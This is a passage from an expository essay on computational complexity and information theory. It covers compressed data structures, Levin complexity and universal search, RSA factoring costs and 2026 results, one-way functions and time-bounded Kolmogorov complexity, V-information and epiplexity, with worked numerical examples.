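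For general functions, nobody knows how far Hellman's trade-off is from the best possible. Yao's lower bound applies to them too, but it would allow S and T both to be √N, while Hellman's method needs N^(2/3) for each. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2019) report in *The Function-Inversion Problem* that Hellman's method can recover a key of the widely used cipher AES-128 with space and time of about 2^86 each, which is out of reach for any realistic attacker. A method that matched Yao's bound would need only 2^64 of each. They also show that raising the bound is hard because any improvement would imply new lower bounds for a type of circuit, which researchers have long been unable to prove. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul have matched Yao's bound for tables only slightly smaller than a complete reverse table. They can make the table t times smaller with searches of about t steps, for t up to roughly log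 N / log log N.

### Whether compression slows reading

A store can be close to its minimum size and still be fast to read. For example, a reader may want to know how many 1s come before a certain position in a random string of 2^30 bits, which no code can shorten. Counting from the beginning could mean reading 17 million 64-bit words. If the store also holds a running total for every 1,024 bits, the reader needs one total and at most 16 words. The totals take 30 bits each and add about 3% to the size. Data structures that stay within a small margin of the minimum size and still allow fast queries are called *succinct*.

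The minimum can be well below the size of a plain list. A million ten-digit phone numbers written one after another take about 33 million bits, but 18.5 million of those only record the order. A store that records only which numbers are in the set needs about 14.7 million. Farach-Colton and colleagues report that, for dictionaries that allow both insertions and deletions, the least time needed to keep the waste to a constant number of bits per key is on the order of log* n. This is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to get down to 1, which is 5 for a million keys.

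Hellman's checkpoints also reduce the space needed to make a directory searchable in both directions. Storing a function and its inverse separately doubles the space. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul describe an earlier structure, by Munro, Raman, Raman and Rao, that supports lookups in both directions in (1 + ε) times the space of the function alone, with a search time proportional to 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, adding reverse lookups takes 10% more space instead of 100%.

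Text is harder to search because a reader may look for any sequence of letters. *Data Structures Lower Bounds and Popular Conjectures* (2021) describes a close equivalence between inverting a function and searching a text for short patterns, so an efficient method for either gives an efficient method for the other. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan show this for a small index added to a text that stays in its original form. Compressed text indexes instead rearrange the text itself.

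Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini published the best-known compressed text index, the FM-index, in 2000. To index the word *banana*, it adds an end marker $, sorts all seven rotations of the result with $ first, and keeps only the last letter of each, which gives annb$aa. Because the rotations are sorted, the first letter of each row follows from the letter counts alone: row 1 starts with $, rows 2 to 4 with a, row 5 with b, and rows 6 and 7 with n.

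To count the occurrences of *ana*, the reader works backwards from the last letter. Rows 2 to 4 start with a. The stored letters in those rows, n, n and b, are the ones that come just before each a in the text. The two n's are the first and second in the stored string, so they correspond to the first and second rows that start with n, rows 6 and 7. The stored letters there are the second and third a's in the string, which correspond to rows 3 and 4. Two rows remain, so *ana* occurs twice. Each step only requires counting how often a letter appears up to a certain row, which running totals make fast. The work grows with the length of the pattern and hardly at all with the length of the text. The rearranged text also compresses well because it tends to bring identical letters together.

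Very repetitive text can shrink much further if a *grammar* describes it. One rule might define A₁ as ab, the next A₂ as A₁A₁, the next A₃ as A₂A₂, and so on. Thirty such rules describe a string of 2^30 letters. If each rule also records the length of its result, a reader can find the letter at any position in about 30 steps by starting at the last rule and choosing the left or right half at each step. *Random Access to Grammar Compressed Strings* (Bille, Landau and colleagues, 2010) showed that a reader can reach any letter of a text of length N in about log N steps, using space proportional to the grammar's size, even if the grammar is lopsided, with a long sequence of rules that each add a single letter.

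Here compression does slow reading. In an uncompressed text, the reader can go straight to any position. Elad Verbin and Wei Yu proved that no structure close to the size of the grammar can match this for every text. As *Grammar Boosting* (2023) states the result, for a text of N letters, a structure larger than the grammar by at most a fixed power of log N must sometimes take at least on the order of log N / log log N probes. For 2^30 letters this is about 6, so the slowdown is small, and it applies mainly to finding the position. *Random Access in Grammar-Compressed Strings* (2026), which settles the best trade-off between size and speed in almost every case, shows that once a reader has reached a position, it can extract a passage as fast as from uncompressed text, if the structure is at least as large as the grammar.

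Compression slows lookups by an amount that depends on which kinds of description are allowed. A lookup in a succinct structure takes a few extra reads, while in a grammar the number of extra reads grows with the logarithm of the text's length. If any program can serve as a description, no computable function bounds the slowdown, as the first n bits of Omega show.

### Maps and lists of distances

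Philosophers of cognitive science often argue that brains use maps because maps make certain questions easier to answer. Mann points out that this advantage cannot come from maps carrying more information. Suppose a two-letter sign such as AB means that person A is taller than person B. With eight people there are 56 possible signs, and if all are equally likely, each carries log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. The two letters without their order account for 4.8 bits, and the order adds one more. A set of 56 arbitrary symbols with no internal structure, one for each possible fact, would carry the same 5.8 bits per symbol.

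The advantage would then have to lie in processing. Mann shares the intuition that it does, but argues that complexity theory does not yet support this. Researchers generally accept that a problem stays in the same complexity class whatever format the input takes, so a map cannot make an intractable problem tractable. Mann suggests comparing particular algorithms instead of complexity classes.

For example, the positions of 100 places on a flat plain can be stored as a map, with two coordinates for each place, or as a table of the distance between each pair of places. The counts below assume that the reader knows where each number is stored.

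| | Map | Distance table |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 200 | 4,950 |
| New numbers for a 101st place | 2 | 100 |
| Finding one distance | 4 reads, 6 calculations | 1 read |
| Finding the nearest place to a given one | 200 reads, about 500 calculations, 98 comparisons | 99 reads, 98 comparisons |

The map is much smaller and easier to extend, but the reader has to calculate each distance by subtracting the two pairs of coordinates, squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root. If every read, write and calculation counts as one step, the table saves 9 steps per distance but takes 98 more steps to extend for each new place, not counting the work of obtaining the new distances. The table is therefore better for an agent that looks up more than about 11 distances for each place it adds, and the map is better for one that looks up fewer.

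The example also supports Mann's point about complexity classes. Converting the map into the table takes about 30,000 calculations, and the number grows only as n² for n places. If a reader can answer a question in polynomial time from the table, it can also do so from the map. Converting the table back into a map is also fast, but the distances do not determine which way is north, where the places are on the Earth, or whether the layout is a mirror image. Three more numbers and one bit would supply this information.

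The map can be so small only because the places lie on a plain and the decoder contains Pythagoras's theorem. Travel times by road follow no such formula, so 4,950 of them might not compress to anywhere near 200 numbers.

Researchers who study data structures routinely make comparisons of this kind, so some of the formal tools Mann asks for already exist. It is harder to know how to weight each step for a brain. Mann notes that steps given equal weight in a model of computation may use very different amounts of energy in a brain, and a brain might judge a distance on its map without doing anything like taking a square root.

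Mann also mentions error tolerance as a possible advantage of maps, because a small error in a map may cause only a small error in the answer. The distance table shares this advantage. Moving one place on the map by a kilometre changes up to 99 distances, each by at most a kilometre, while a one-kilometre error in the table affects a single distance. With arbitrary symbols, mistaking one for another could produce any answer. The table's redundancy can also expose large errors, which is an advantage over the map. If A is 5 km from B and B is 5 km from C, an entry of 30 km between A and C must be wrong, but a misplaced point on a map still gives consistent distances.

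## Adding running time to description length

Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long a program may run, but *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* does. For a time limit t, K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(|x|) steps, where |x| is the length of x. The limit depends on the length of the output because even a very short program can produce a long output. For example, a program that prints a million zeros can be only a few dozen bits long, but it needs at least a million steps.

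K^t(x) is never less than K(x). It is at most a constant more than |x|, provided the limit leaves enough time to copy out a string, because a program can contain x and print it. Teixeira and colleagues note that switching to another universal computer can also change the running time, but by at most a logarithmic factor. Unlike K, K^t is computable, because a reader can run every program up to the length of x for the permitted time and see which print x, although this takes about 2^n times t(n) steps for an n-bit string.

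The choice of t is arbitrary. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a measure that needs no time limit because it adds a charge for running time. *Levin complexity*, written Kt without a superscript, is

Kt(x) = min { |d| + log T(d) : program d outputs x },

where T(d) is the running time of d and the logarithm is to base 2. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. If a 30-bit program prints x in 2^40 steps and a 50-bit program prints it in 2^10 steps, their totals are 70 and 60, so Kt(x) is at most 60.

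### Universal search

Levin's exchange rate comes from *universal search*, a method of searching for programs. Suppose a reader has x and wants a program that prints it. Levin's search runs in phases, because a reader who tested programs one at a time could get stuck on one that runs forever. In phase k, the reader runs every program of length ℓ, for each ℓ up to k, for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so a program gets half as much time as one that is one bit shorter. If no complete program is the beginning of another, as in the definition of Omega, the values of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs add up to at most 1, and phase k takes at most 2^k steps.

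For example, suppose the best program for x has 3 bits and needs 20 steps. It gets 16 steps in phase 7 and 32 in phase 8, so it finishes in phase 8. The eight phases together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 steps. Kt(x) is 3 + log 20, or about 7.3, and 2^Kt is 160. In general, the search ends within 4 × 2^Kt steps, not counting the overhead of switching between programs. It can't end much sooner, because some short program of c bits loops forever and uses 2^(k−c) steps in every phase k from c onwards. The search time is therefore 2^Kt up to a constant factor, so Kt is the logarithm of the search time up to an added constant.

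The same search can answer any question whose answers are quick to check. To factor a number N, the reader gives N to every program as input and tests whether any output divides it. If some program d finds a factor in T steps, including the check, the search succeeds within about 4 × 2^|d| × T steps. The multiplier 2^|d| doesn't depend on N, so if a polynomial-time factoring program exists, universal search already factors in polynomial time, even though nobody has found that program. But if the program has 1,000 bits, 2^|d| is a number with 302 digits, so the search is useless in practice.

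### Factoring a 2,048-bit number

The public-key encryption method RSA publishes a number N and keeps its two prime factors, p and q, secret. In a common version, N has 2,048 binary digits and each prime has 1,024. A short program can find p from N by trying one divisor after another, so K(p|N) is a small constant, but the program would need more than 2^1,000 divisions.

The fastest published method for numbers of this size is the *general number field sieve*. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the usual security estimate of 2^112 operations, which would take about 165 million years at 10^18 operations a second. If the sieve program is c bits long, its length plus the logarithm of its running time is c + 112. Conditional Levin complexity, Kt(p|N), is the smallest such total for any program that takes N as input and outputs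 p, so it is at most c + 112.

The constant c is the same for every N and becomes negligible next to the logarithm of the running time for very large numbers, but not at 2,048 bits. A sieve program probably takes several thousand bits, while a program that already contains p takes little more than 1,024 and prints p almost at once. The second program has a lower total, but it works for only one key, like the program in the first section that prints one subscriber's name without opening the directory. A reader who has a general factoring program doesn't have to search for one, so the relevant figure is the 112 bits of running time.

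Storing p next to N barely changes the Kolmogorov complexity of the store, because a short program can compute p from N, but storing p saves the reader 2^112 steps.

### Factoring results from 2026

Several advances in factoring or RSA in 2026 take at most a few bits off the 112. In September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, this took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $414,000, spread over two weeks on a cluster. Lu used the number field sieve with faster software, which cut the computation in the longest stage about tenfold. A tenfold saving reduces the base-2 logarithm of the running time by about 3.3 bits.

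Attackers can also share work between keys of the same length. The Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes a method found by Google DeepMind's AI agents that cuts the average work for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30, or about 5 bits. The method does not threaten 2,048-bit keys.

The attack that Tom's Hardware describes needs only 2^90 operations for a 2,048-bit key, but it requires more than the public key. It works against "textbook" RSA, which applies the basic formula to any number it receives. The attacker first has to run billions of numbers through a device that holds the private key. The device's outputs are additional data, so the 2^90 figure doesn't measure the work needed to find p from N alone.

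Other results improve what mathematicians can prove about factoring. The analysis of the number field sieve relies on unproved assumptions, and the best bound without them dated from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports on a better bound from Google's AI system Cogentic. These bounds use the notation

L[a, c] = exp(c (ln N)^a (ln ln N)^(1−a)).

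The 1992 bound is L[1/2, 1] and the new one is L[1/3, 105]. A lower first parameter means slower growth for very large N. The sieve's estimated time is about L[1/3, 1.92]. For a 2,048-bit number, these formulas without their lower-order terms give about 2^117 steps for the sieve, 2^146 for the 1992 bound and 2^6,400 for the new bound. At that size, the new bound is far worse than trial division. It is lower than the 1992 bound only for numbers of more than about 60 trillion binary digits.

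Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proved that a method that makes no random choices can factor N in time that is eventually less than any fixed positive power of N. The previous bound for such methods was about N^(1/5), or 2^410 for a 2,048-bit number. The new bound doesn't make the method faster than the sieve for real keys.

In late November, rumours circulated that an AI laboratory could factor in polynomial time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that the paper Anthropic then published was about lattice-based encryption, a different method designed to withstand quantum computers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) adds that breaking real keys this way would take at least 10^301 quantum operations.

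Even a polynomial-time factoring algorithm might leave 2,048-bit keys safe. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* considers an algorithm that takes n^10 steps to factor an n-bit number. For n = 2,048, that is 2^110 steps (about 1.3 × 10^33), close to the current estimate of 2^112 steps to break such a key.

### Unpacking and discovery

A reader who wants to use a short description of data may face two kinds of work. *Unpacking* is running a program the reader already has. *Discovery* is finding the program when the reader has only its output. K^t limits the work of unpacking, but a low K^t does not mean discovery is easy.

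A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits in a fraction of a second. The K^t of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. A reader with the seed can reproduce the string and use it to decode a message that someone encrypted by flipping its bits wherever the string has a 1. Without the seed, a reader might have to try 2^256 seeds, and if the generator is secure, the string is no more useful to them than a million coin tosses.

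Other strings with low K^t are easy to work out. For example, a generator can compute each new bit from the previous 256. A fixed rule selects some of those positions, and the new bit is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1s. The rule and the first 256 bits of output take 512 bits to describe, so K^t is low here too. But a reader who sees 512 consecutive bits of output can write down 256 linear equations for the 256 unknown choices in the rule. Solving them takes about 256³, or 17 million, steps, after which the reader can predict every later bit.

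Kt doesn't separate these two cases well. Universal search would typically take more than 2^256 steps for either string, because it tries programs blindly, whereas the equations use patterns in the data. Kt therefore measures the work required by one method of discovery, and a reader with a better method may need to do far less.

### One-way functions and K^t

Finding a seed from its output means inverting a function that is fast to compute. Such a function f is *one-way* if inverting it is infeasible on typical inputs. More exactly, a program receives f(x) for a random n-bit x and succeeds if it returns any input that f maps to f(x). As n grows, the success rate of every polynomial-time program, including randomized ones, must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. Multiplying two random primes of equal length is a standard candidate.

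If every output of f comes from only one input, K(x|f(x)) is at most a constant, because a program can try all inputs until it finds x. The time-limited version, K^t(x|f(x)), can be much larger. *One-Way Functions Using Algorithmic and Classical Information Theories* relates the average of K^t(x|f(x)) to measures of how hard f is to invert.

The exact definition of a pseudorandom generator, as Finzi and colleagues state it, requires every polynomial-time test to accept the generator's outputs almost as often as it accepts random strings, with a difference that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the seed's length. A reader with unlimited time can easily tell the outputs from random strings, because 256-bit seeds can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible outputs. A secure generator that stretches its seed enough is a one-way function, since a program that could recover seeds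 could recognise the outputs. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved the harder converse in the 1990s, that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is *mildly hard on average*. K^t is mildly hard on average if every fast algorithm gets it wrong for at least some fixed inverse power of n as a share of n-bit strings. If that share is 1/n², for example, every fast algorithm is wrong for at least one in a million strings of 1,000 bits. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t of at least (1 + ε)n steps, with ε greater than 0.

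The one-way function built from the hardness of K^t takes as input a length ℓ and slightly more than n random bits. It runs the first ℓ of those bits as a program for the permitted time and returns ℓ together with the output. If a fast program could always invert this function, a reader could find K^t(x) by running that program on (1, x), then (2, x), and so on. The first ℓ for which the inversion succeeds is K^t(x).

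The argument still works if the inverter fails on rare outputs. Each n-bit string x has a program of at most n bits plus a constant, so a random input to the function contains the right ℓ and the right program for x with probability at least about 2^(−n)/n, up to a constant factor. A uniformly chosen n-bit string equals x with probability 2^(−n). The inverter's failure rate on uniformly chosen strings is therefore at most about n times its failure rate on the function's outputs. If its failure rate on outputs is low enough, the reader finds K^t for nearly all strings, which contradicts the assumption that K^t is hard.

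The proof of the other direction starts with a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have lower K^t than most random strings, so an algorithm that computes K^t could recognise them. But the outputs of an ordinary generator are so rare among all strings that an algorithm could get every one of them wrong and still be right almost always. Liu and Pass therefore use the one-way function to build a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and keeps almost all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with very few errors must get many of them right.

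*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns description length under a time limit, not the certification of randomness without one. Later work extended the result to related tasks. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes a theorem by Rahul Ilango, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam that one-way functions exist exactly when approximating ordinary K is hard on average for strings from some source that a fast program can sample. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) proves the same equivalence for finding a description of nearly minimal length. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) gives a similar equivalence for programs that make random choices.

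### Symmetry of information

Without a time limit, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x:

K(x) + K(y|x) ≈ K(y) + K(x|y).

Describing one string and then using it to describe a second takes the same total number of bits in either order, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the strings' complexity. This property is called *symmetry of information*. For example, Kolmogorov's table x of a million random digits takes about 3.32 million bits to describe, and the table y of the last digits of their squares takes almost no more once x is known. In the other order, y takes 2.52 million bits, and x takes another 0.8 million once y is known.

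A time limit appears to break the symmetry. Describing the two primes first takes a little over 2,000 bits, and their product N then takes almost none because multiplication is fast. Describing N first also takes a little over 2,000 bits, but computing the primes from it within the time limit takes a longer program. If a program of m bits could do this within 2^40 steps, a reader could find the primes by running every program of up to m bits for that long, which takes about 2^(m+41) steps. If factoring a typical key really takes 2^112 steps, m must be at least 71, so describing N first takes dozens of bits more in total.

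In the 1990s, Luc Longpré and co-authors proved that time-bounded symmetry of information fails if one-way functions exist. A 2023 theorem states that, for a version of K^t in which programs can consult a shared random string, one-way functions exist exactly when symmetry fails for many of the pairs (x, y) from some source that a fast program can sample. Goldberg and Kabanets proved in *A Simpler Proof of the Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Polynomial Hierarchy* that time-bounded symmetry holds if NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check, are also easy to solve on average.

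Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira, in *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity*, continued this work with pKt, a probabilistic version of Levin's Kt. They showed that one-way functions would follow from a worst-case assumption about exponential-time problems if the failure of symmetry of information for some pairs implied its failure on average. They left that implication unproven.

### What is proved and what is assumed

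| Statement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time | Proved in 1981 |
| One-way functions exist exactly when K^t is mildly hard on average | Proved in 2020 |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | Proved in 2026 |
| P ≠ NP | Open |
| One-way functions exist | Open; would imply P ≠ NP |
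| Factoring a 2,048-bit product of two primes takes about 2^112 steps | Estimate for the best published method; no proof that a faster one is impossible |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | Refuted in 2026 |

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 comparisons, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group. Fortnow does not expect a solution to P versus NP soon.

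If P equals NP, one-way functions can't exist, because a proposed inverse is quick to check and would therefore also be quick to find. But P ≠ NP would not prove that they exist. NP problems might be hard only in rare cases, or they might be hard on average even though one-way functions don't exist. Impagliazzo named the second possibility Pessiland. *On Building Fine-Grained One-Way Functions from Strong Average-Case Hardness* describes ruling it out as a long-standing open problem.

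The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, shortcuts make the determinant easy to compute. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude proved that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent if a program may use only addition and multiplication. This lower limit applies only to that restricted kind of computation, so it leaves P versus NP open.

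3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. Under a stronger version, the best possible time approaches 2^n as the number of alternatives per condition grows.

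An OpenAI model refuted both in October 2026. Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For n variables, it is 2 raised to the power of a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks very slowly, from 1 for 2^16 variables to 3/4 for 2^64 and 1/2 for 2^256. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs use.

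The refutation removes support from many other lower limits on running time. For example, the stronger hypothesis implied that finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n takes close to n² steps, about as many as comparing every pair. This may still be true, but the argument for it no longer works. Fortnow adds that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps.

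Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. Many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms for NP problems, and a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy. As the post says, the first reason isn't mathematical evidence. Decades of failed attempts had also made the Exponential Time Hypothesis seem plausible to many researchers, but Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years. He told AFP, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that the result felt like a vindication.

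### New algorithms and old records

RSA Laboratories published the number RSA-260 in 1991. Its digits still determine the same two prime factors, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the factors given the number has not changed. Nobody could find the factors in 1991, but Lu found them in two weeks in 2026. Faster computers and better algorithms account for the difference.

Discovering a new algorithm doesn't change Kt(p|N) either, because Kt is a minimum over all possible programs, including those nobody has written yet. If a short and fast factoring program exists, the Kt of every RSA key's factors has always been low, and discovering the program would only show that earlier estimates were too high. But the work an actual reader has to do depends on which programs that reader has.

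A better algorithm therefore makes stored information more usable without changing the data. For example, an eavesdropper who can't decode a message today can keep it and wait for a better program.

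## Measures that depend on who is reading

Levin complexity has the same value for every reader. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed *V-information*, which counts only what a chosen set of programs can predict from stored information.

### Prediction with a fixed set of programs

The set is called V, and each predictor in it takes an observation x and gives a probability for every possible value of an unknown y. Its penalty is log 1/p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be correct. A predictor that gave the correct value 90% pays 0.15 bits. At 50% it pays 1 bit, and at 10% it pays 3.32 bits. The *predictive V-entropy* is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach or approach:

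H_V(Y|X) = min { average of log 1/f[x](y) : f in V }.

H_V(Y|∅) is the same minimum for predictors that see no observation. V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

V must also let a reader ignore x. If some predictor in V gives a particular forecast for one value of x, V must contain a predictor that always gives that forecast. Seeing x therefore never makes the best average penalty worse, so V-information is never negative.

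The printer in the first section misreported a light's colour one time in ten. A reader who assigns 90% probability to the reported colour saves 0.85 bits when the report is right and loses 2.32 bits when it is wrong. The average saving is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information. The saving in a single case is called pointwise V-information, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative.

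The two measures agree here because the reader's 90% is the true probability. If V contains every possible predictor, one of them always gives the true probabilities, so V-information equals mutual information.

Suppose V is much smaller and contains only predictors that forecast a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2 and a mean that is a linear function of x. Measured with natural logarithms, the penalty is then the squared error plus a constant, so V-information is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains. If a regression on height reduces the variance of people's weights from 100 to 36 square kilograms, R² is 0.64 and the V-information is 64. In grams, R² is still 0.64, but the V-information is 64 million, because the predictors' variance is fixed at 1/2 whatever the units.

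### The exclusive-or of two bits

Processing a record cannot increase its mutual information with the target (the data-processing inequality), because an unlimited reader can do any processing itself. It can apply t to a record x and then predict whatever it could have predicted from t(x). For V-information, this argument works only if V contains the predictor that applies t and then makes the forecast. If it doesn't, processing can increase V-information.

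For example, let A and B be fair, independent bits. Their *exclusive-or* is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Together they determine it completely, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. Now let V be the set of logistic predictors, which compute a score

z = a + bA + cB

and give the value 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A good predictor would have negative scores when A and B are both 0 or both 1, and positive scores in the other two cases. But the scores for "both 0" and "both 1" are a and a + b + c, and the other two are a + c and a + b. Each pair adds up to 2a + b + c, so the predictor can't make one pair negative and the other positive.

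The predictor can get three of the four cases right. With a = −1 and b = c = 2, the scores are −1, 1, 1 and 3. The first three give the correct answer a probability of 73%, but when both bits are 1, the predictor gives 95% to the wrong answer. The average penalty is 1.44 bits, more than the 1 bit for always assigning 50%. No choice of a, b and c brings the average below 1 bit, because the penalty is a convex function of the score, so moving one score from 0 in the wrong direction raises the penalty at least as much as moving another equally far in the right direction lowers it. The V-information is therefore 0 bits.

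Now give the predictor the product AB as a third input. The score

z = −10 + 20A + 20B − 40AB

is 10 when the bits differ and −10 when they are the same, so the correct answer always gets more than 99.99%. Larger multiples of this score bring the penalty as close to zero as desired, so the V-information is now 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit all along, since anyone who can multiply can work out AB from A and B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations in general: one that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear way can hold a lot of information about it, of which a linear predictor can use little.

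Xu and colleagues use decryption as their main example. If V is a set of programs that process ordinary language, an encrypted message contains almost no V-information about its subject, and the decrypted message contains much more. V-information also depends on direction. For fast predictors, two primes give full information about their product, but the product may give hardly any about the primes.

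### Video frames and forecasts

Xu and colleagues tested whether they could use V-information to put shuffled video frames in order. They used 10,000 clips of 20 frames, in which two handwritten digits moved around with some randomness. For V, they used a type of neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel. They estimated how much V-information each frame gave about each of the others. An algorithm then chose the tree of links with the highest total V-information, and this tree gave the correct order.

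They then made the motion deterministic, which gave every pair of frames the same mutual information, so mutual information could not help order them. V-information still tended to fall as frames got further apart, because distant frames were harder for the networks to predict. The method could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information when the data have many dimensions. For many sets of predictors, Xu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error halves when the number of samples quadruples.

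*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses V-information to measure how much text, such as news, adds to a forecast based on past values of a series. A linear regression predicts the future values with and without the text, and the increase in R² is the text's contribution. The text enters the regression as a list of numbers computed by another program, so a different program could give a different result for the same text. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) rates images by how useful they are to a limited classifier for a given task.

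### The choice of V and the cost of finding a predictor

The analyst chooses V, and V-information that is low for one choice may be higher for another. Xu and colleagues show this with *fair representations*, which are meant to keep data useful while hiding a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Developers train them against a neural network that tries to recover the attribute. On three standard datasets, the representations hid the attribute well from the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could usually recover more of it. Xu and colleagues see it as an advantage that V-information makes the assumption about the reader explicit.

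Letting V contain all fast programs avoids an arbitrary choice, but if a cipher's key is fixed in advance, one of those programs has the key built in. V-information doesn't account for a predictor's length, so it would count the encrypted messages as fully usable. It would also count a directory as fully usable to a reader whose decoder contains the complete reverse directory.

Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the time to run a predictor but not the time to find it. Suppose each record has 100 random bits and a label, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1s. Let V contain one predictor for each of the 2^100 possible subsets. All of them run fast and one predicts every label correctly, so the V-information is 1 bit.

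A reader who doesn't know the subset must learn it from examples. Slightly more than 100 labelled records are usually enough if the reader can store them all and solve the resulting linear equations, which takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 bits of memory. Ran Raz proved that a reader whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits per record needs exponentially many examples. Both readers have the same V-information, but only the one with enough memory can practically use the records.

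### Splitting data into structure and noise

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". Unlike V-information, it takes the length of the model into account and applies to a whole dataset without reference to a particular question.

Let X be a random dataset of n bits and T a time limit. A model P is a program that, within T(n) steps, can compute the probability of any given dataset and can also generate random datasets with those probabilities. Let P* be the model that minimises

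|P| + average of log 1/P(X),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Epiplexity, S_T, is the length of the best model, and *time-bounded entropy*, H_T, is what that model leaves unpredicted:

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = average of log 1/P*(X).

Suppose only three models are available for a certain dataset.

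| Model | Length | Bits left unpredicted | Total | Total for ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 100,050 |
| B | 600 | 7,000 | 7,600 | 70,600 |
| C | 4,000 | 6,500 | 10,500 | 69,000 |

Model B has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 600 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 7,000. If B and C are too slow for the time limit, A is the best model, and the epiplexity falls to 50 bits. With ten times as much data of the same kind, C has the lowest total because it saves more bits in encoding the data than its extra length adds, and the epiplexity rises to 4,000 bits.

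Sophistication makes a similar split without a time limit, but adding a time limit to its definition doesn't work. A short interpreter that runs any program for a limited time could then serve as the model for every string, and the "data" would be a program that prints the string. Epiplexity rules this out because the model must also compute the probability of any string, which would require this interpreter to check a vast number of programs.

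### Randomness that comes from computation

The table below compares epiplexity and time-bounded entropy with measures from earlier sections for three sources that each produce a million bits. The figures ignore small constants and assume a secure pseudorandom generator.

| Source | Shannon entropy | K^t of a typical output | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Constant | 1,000,000 |
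| A generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 | 256 | Constant | 1,000,000 |
| 0101… or 1010…, each half the time | 1 | Constant | Constant | Constant |

The second row follows from a theorem of Finzi and colleagues. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random k-bit seed, U_k, to n bits. Let ε(k) be the largest difference that a fast test can find between its outputs and truly random strings. For any polynomial time limit,

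n − 2 − n·ε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c  and  S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + n·ε(k),

where c is a constant. In words, a fast reader without the seed finds the output almost completely random and finds almost no structure in it.

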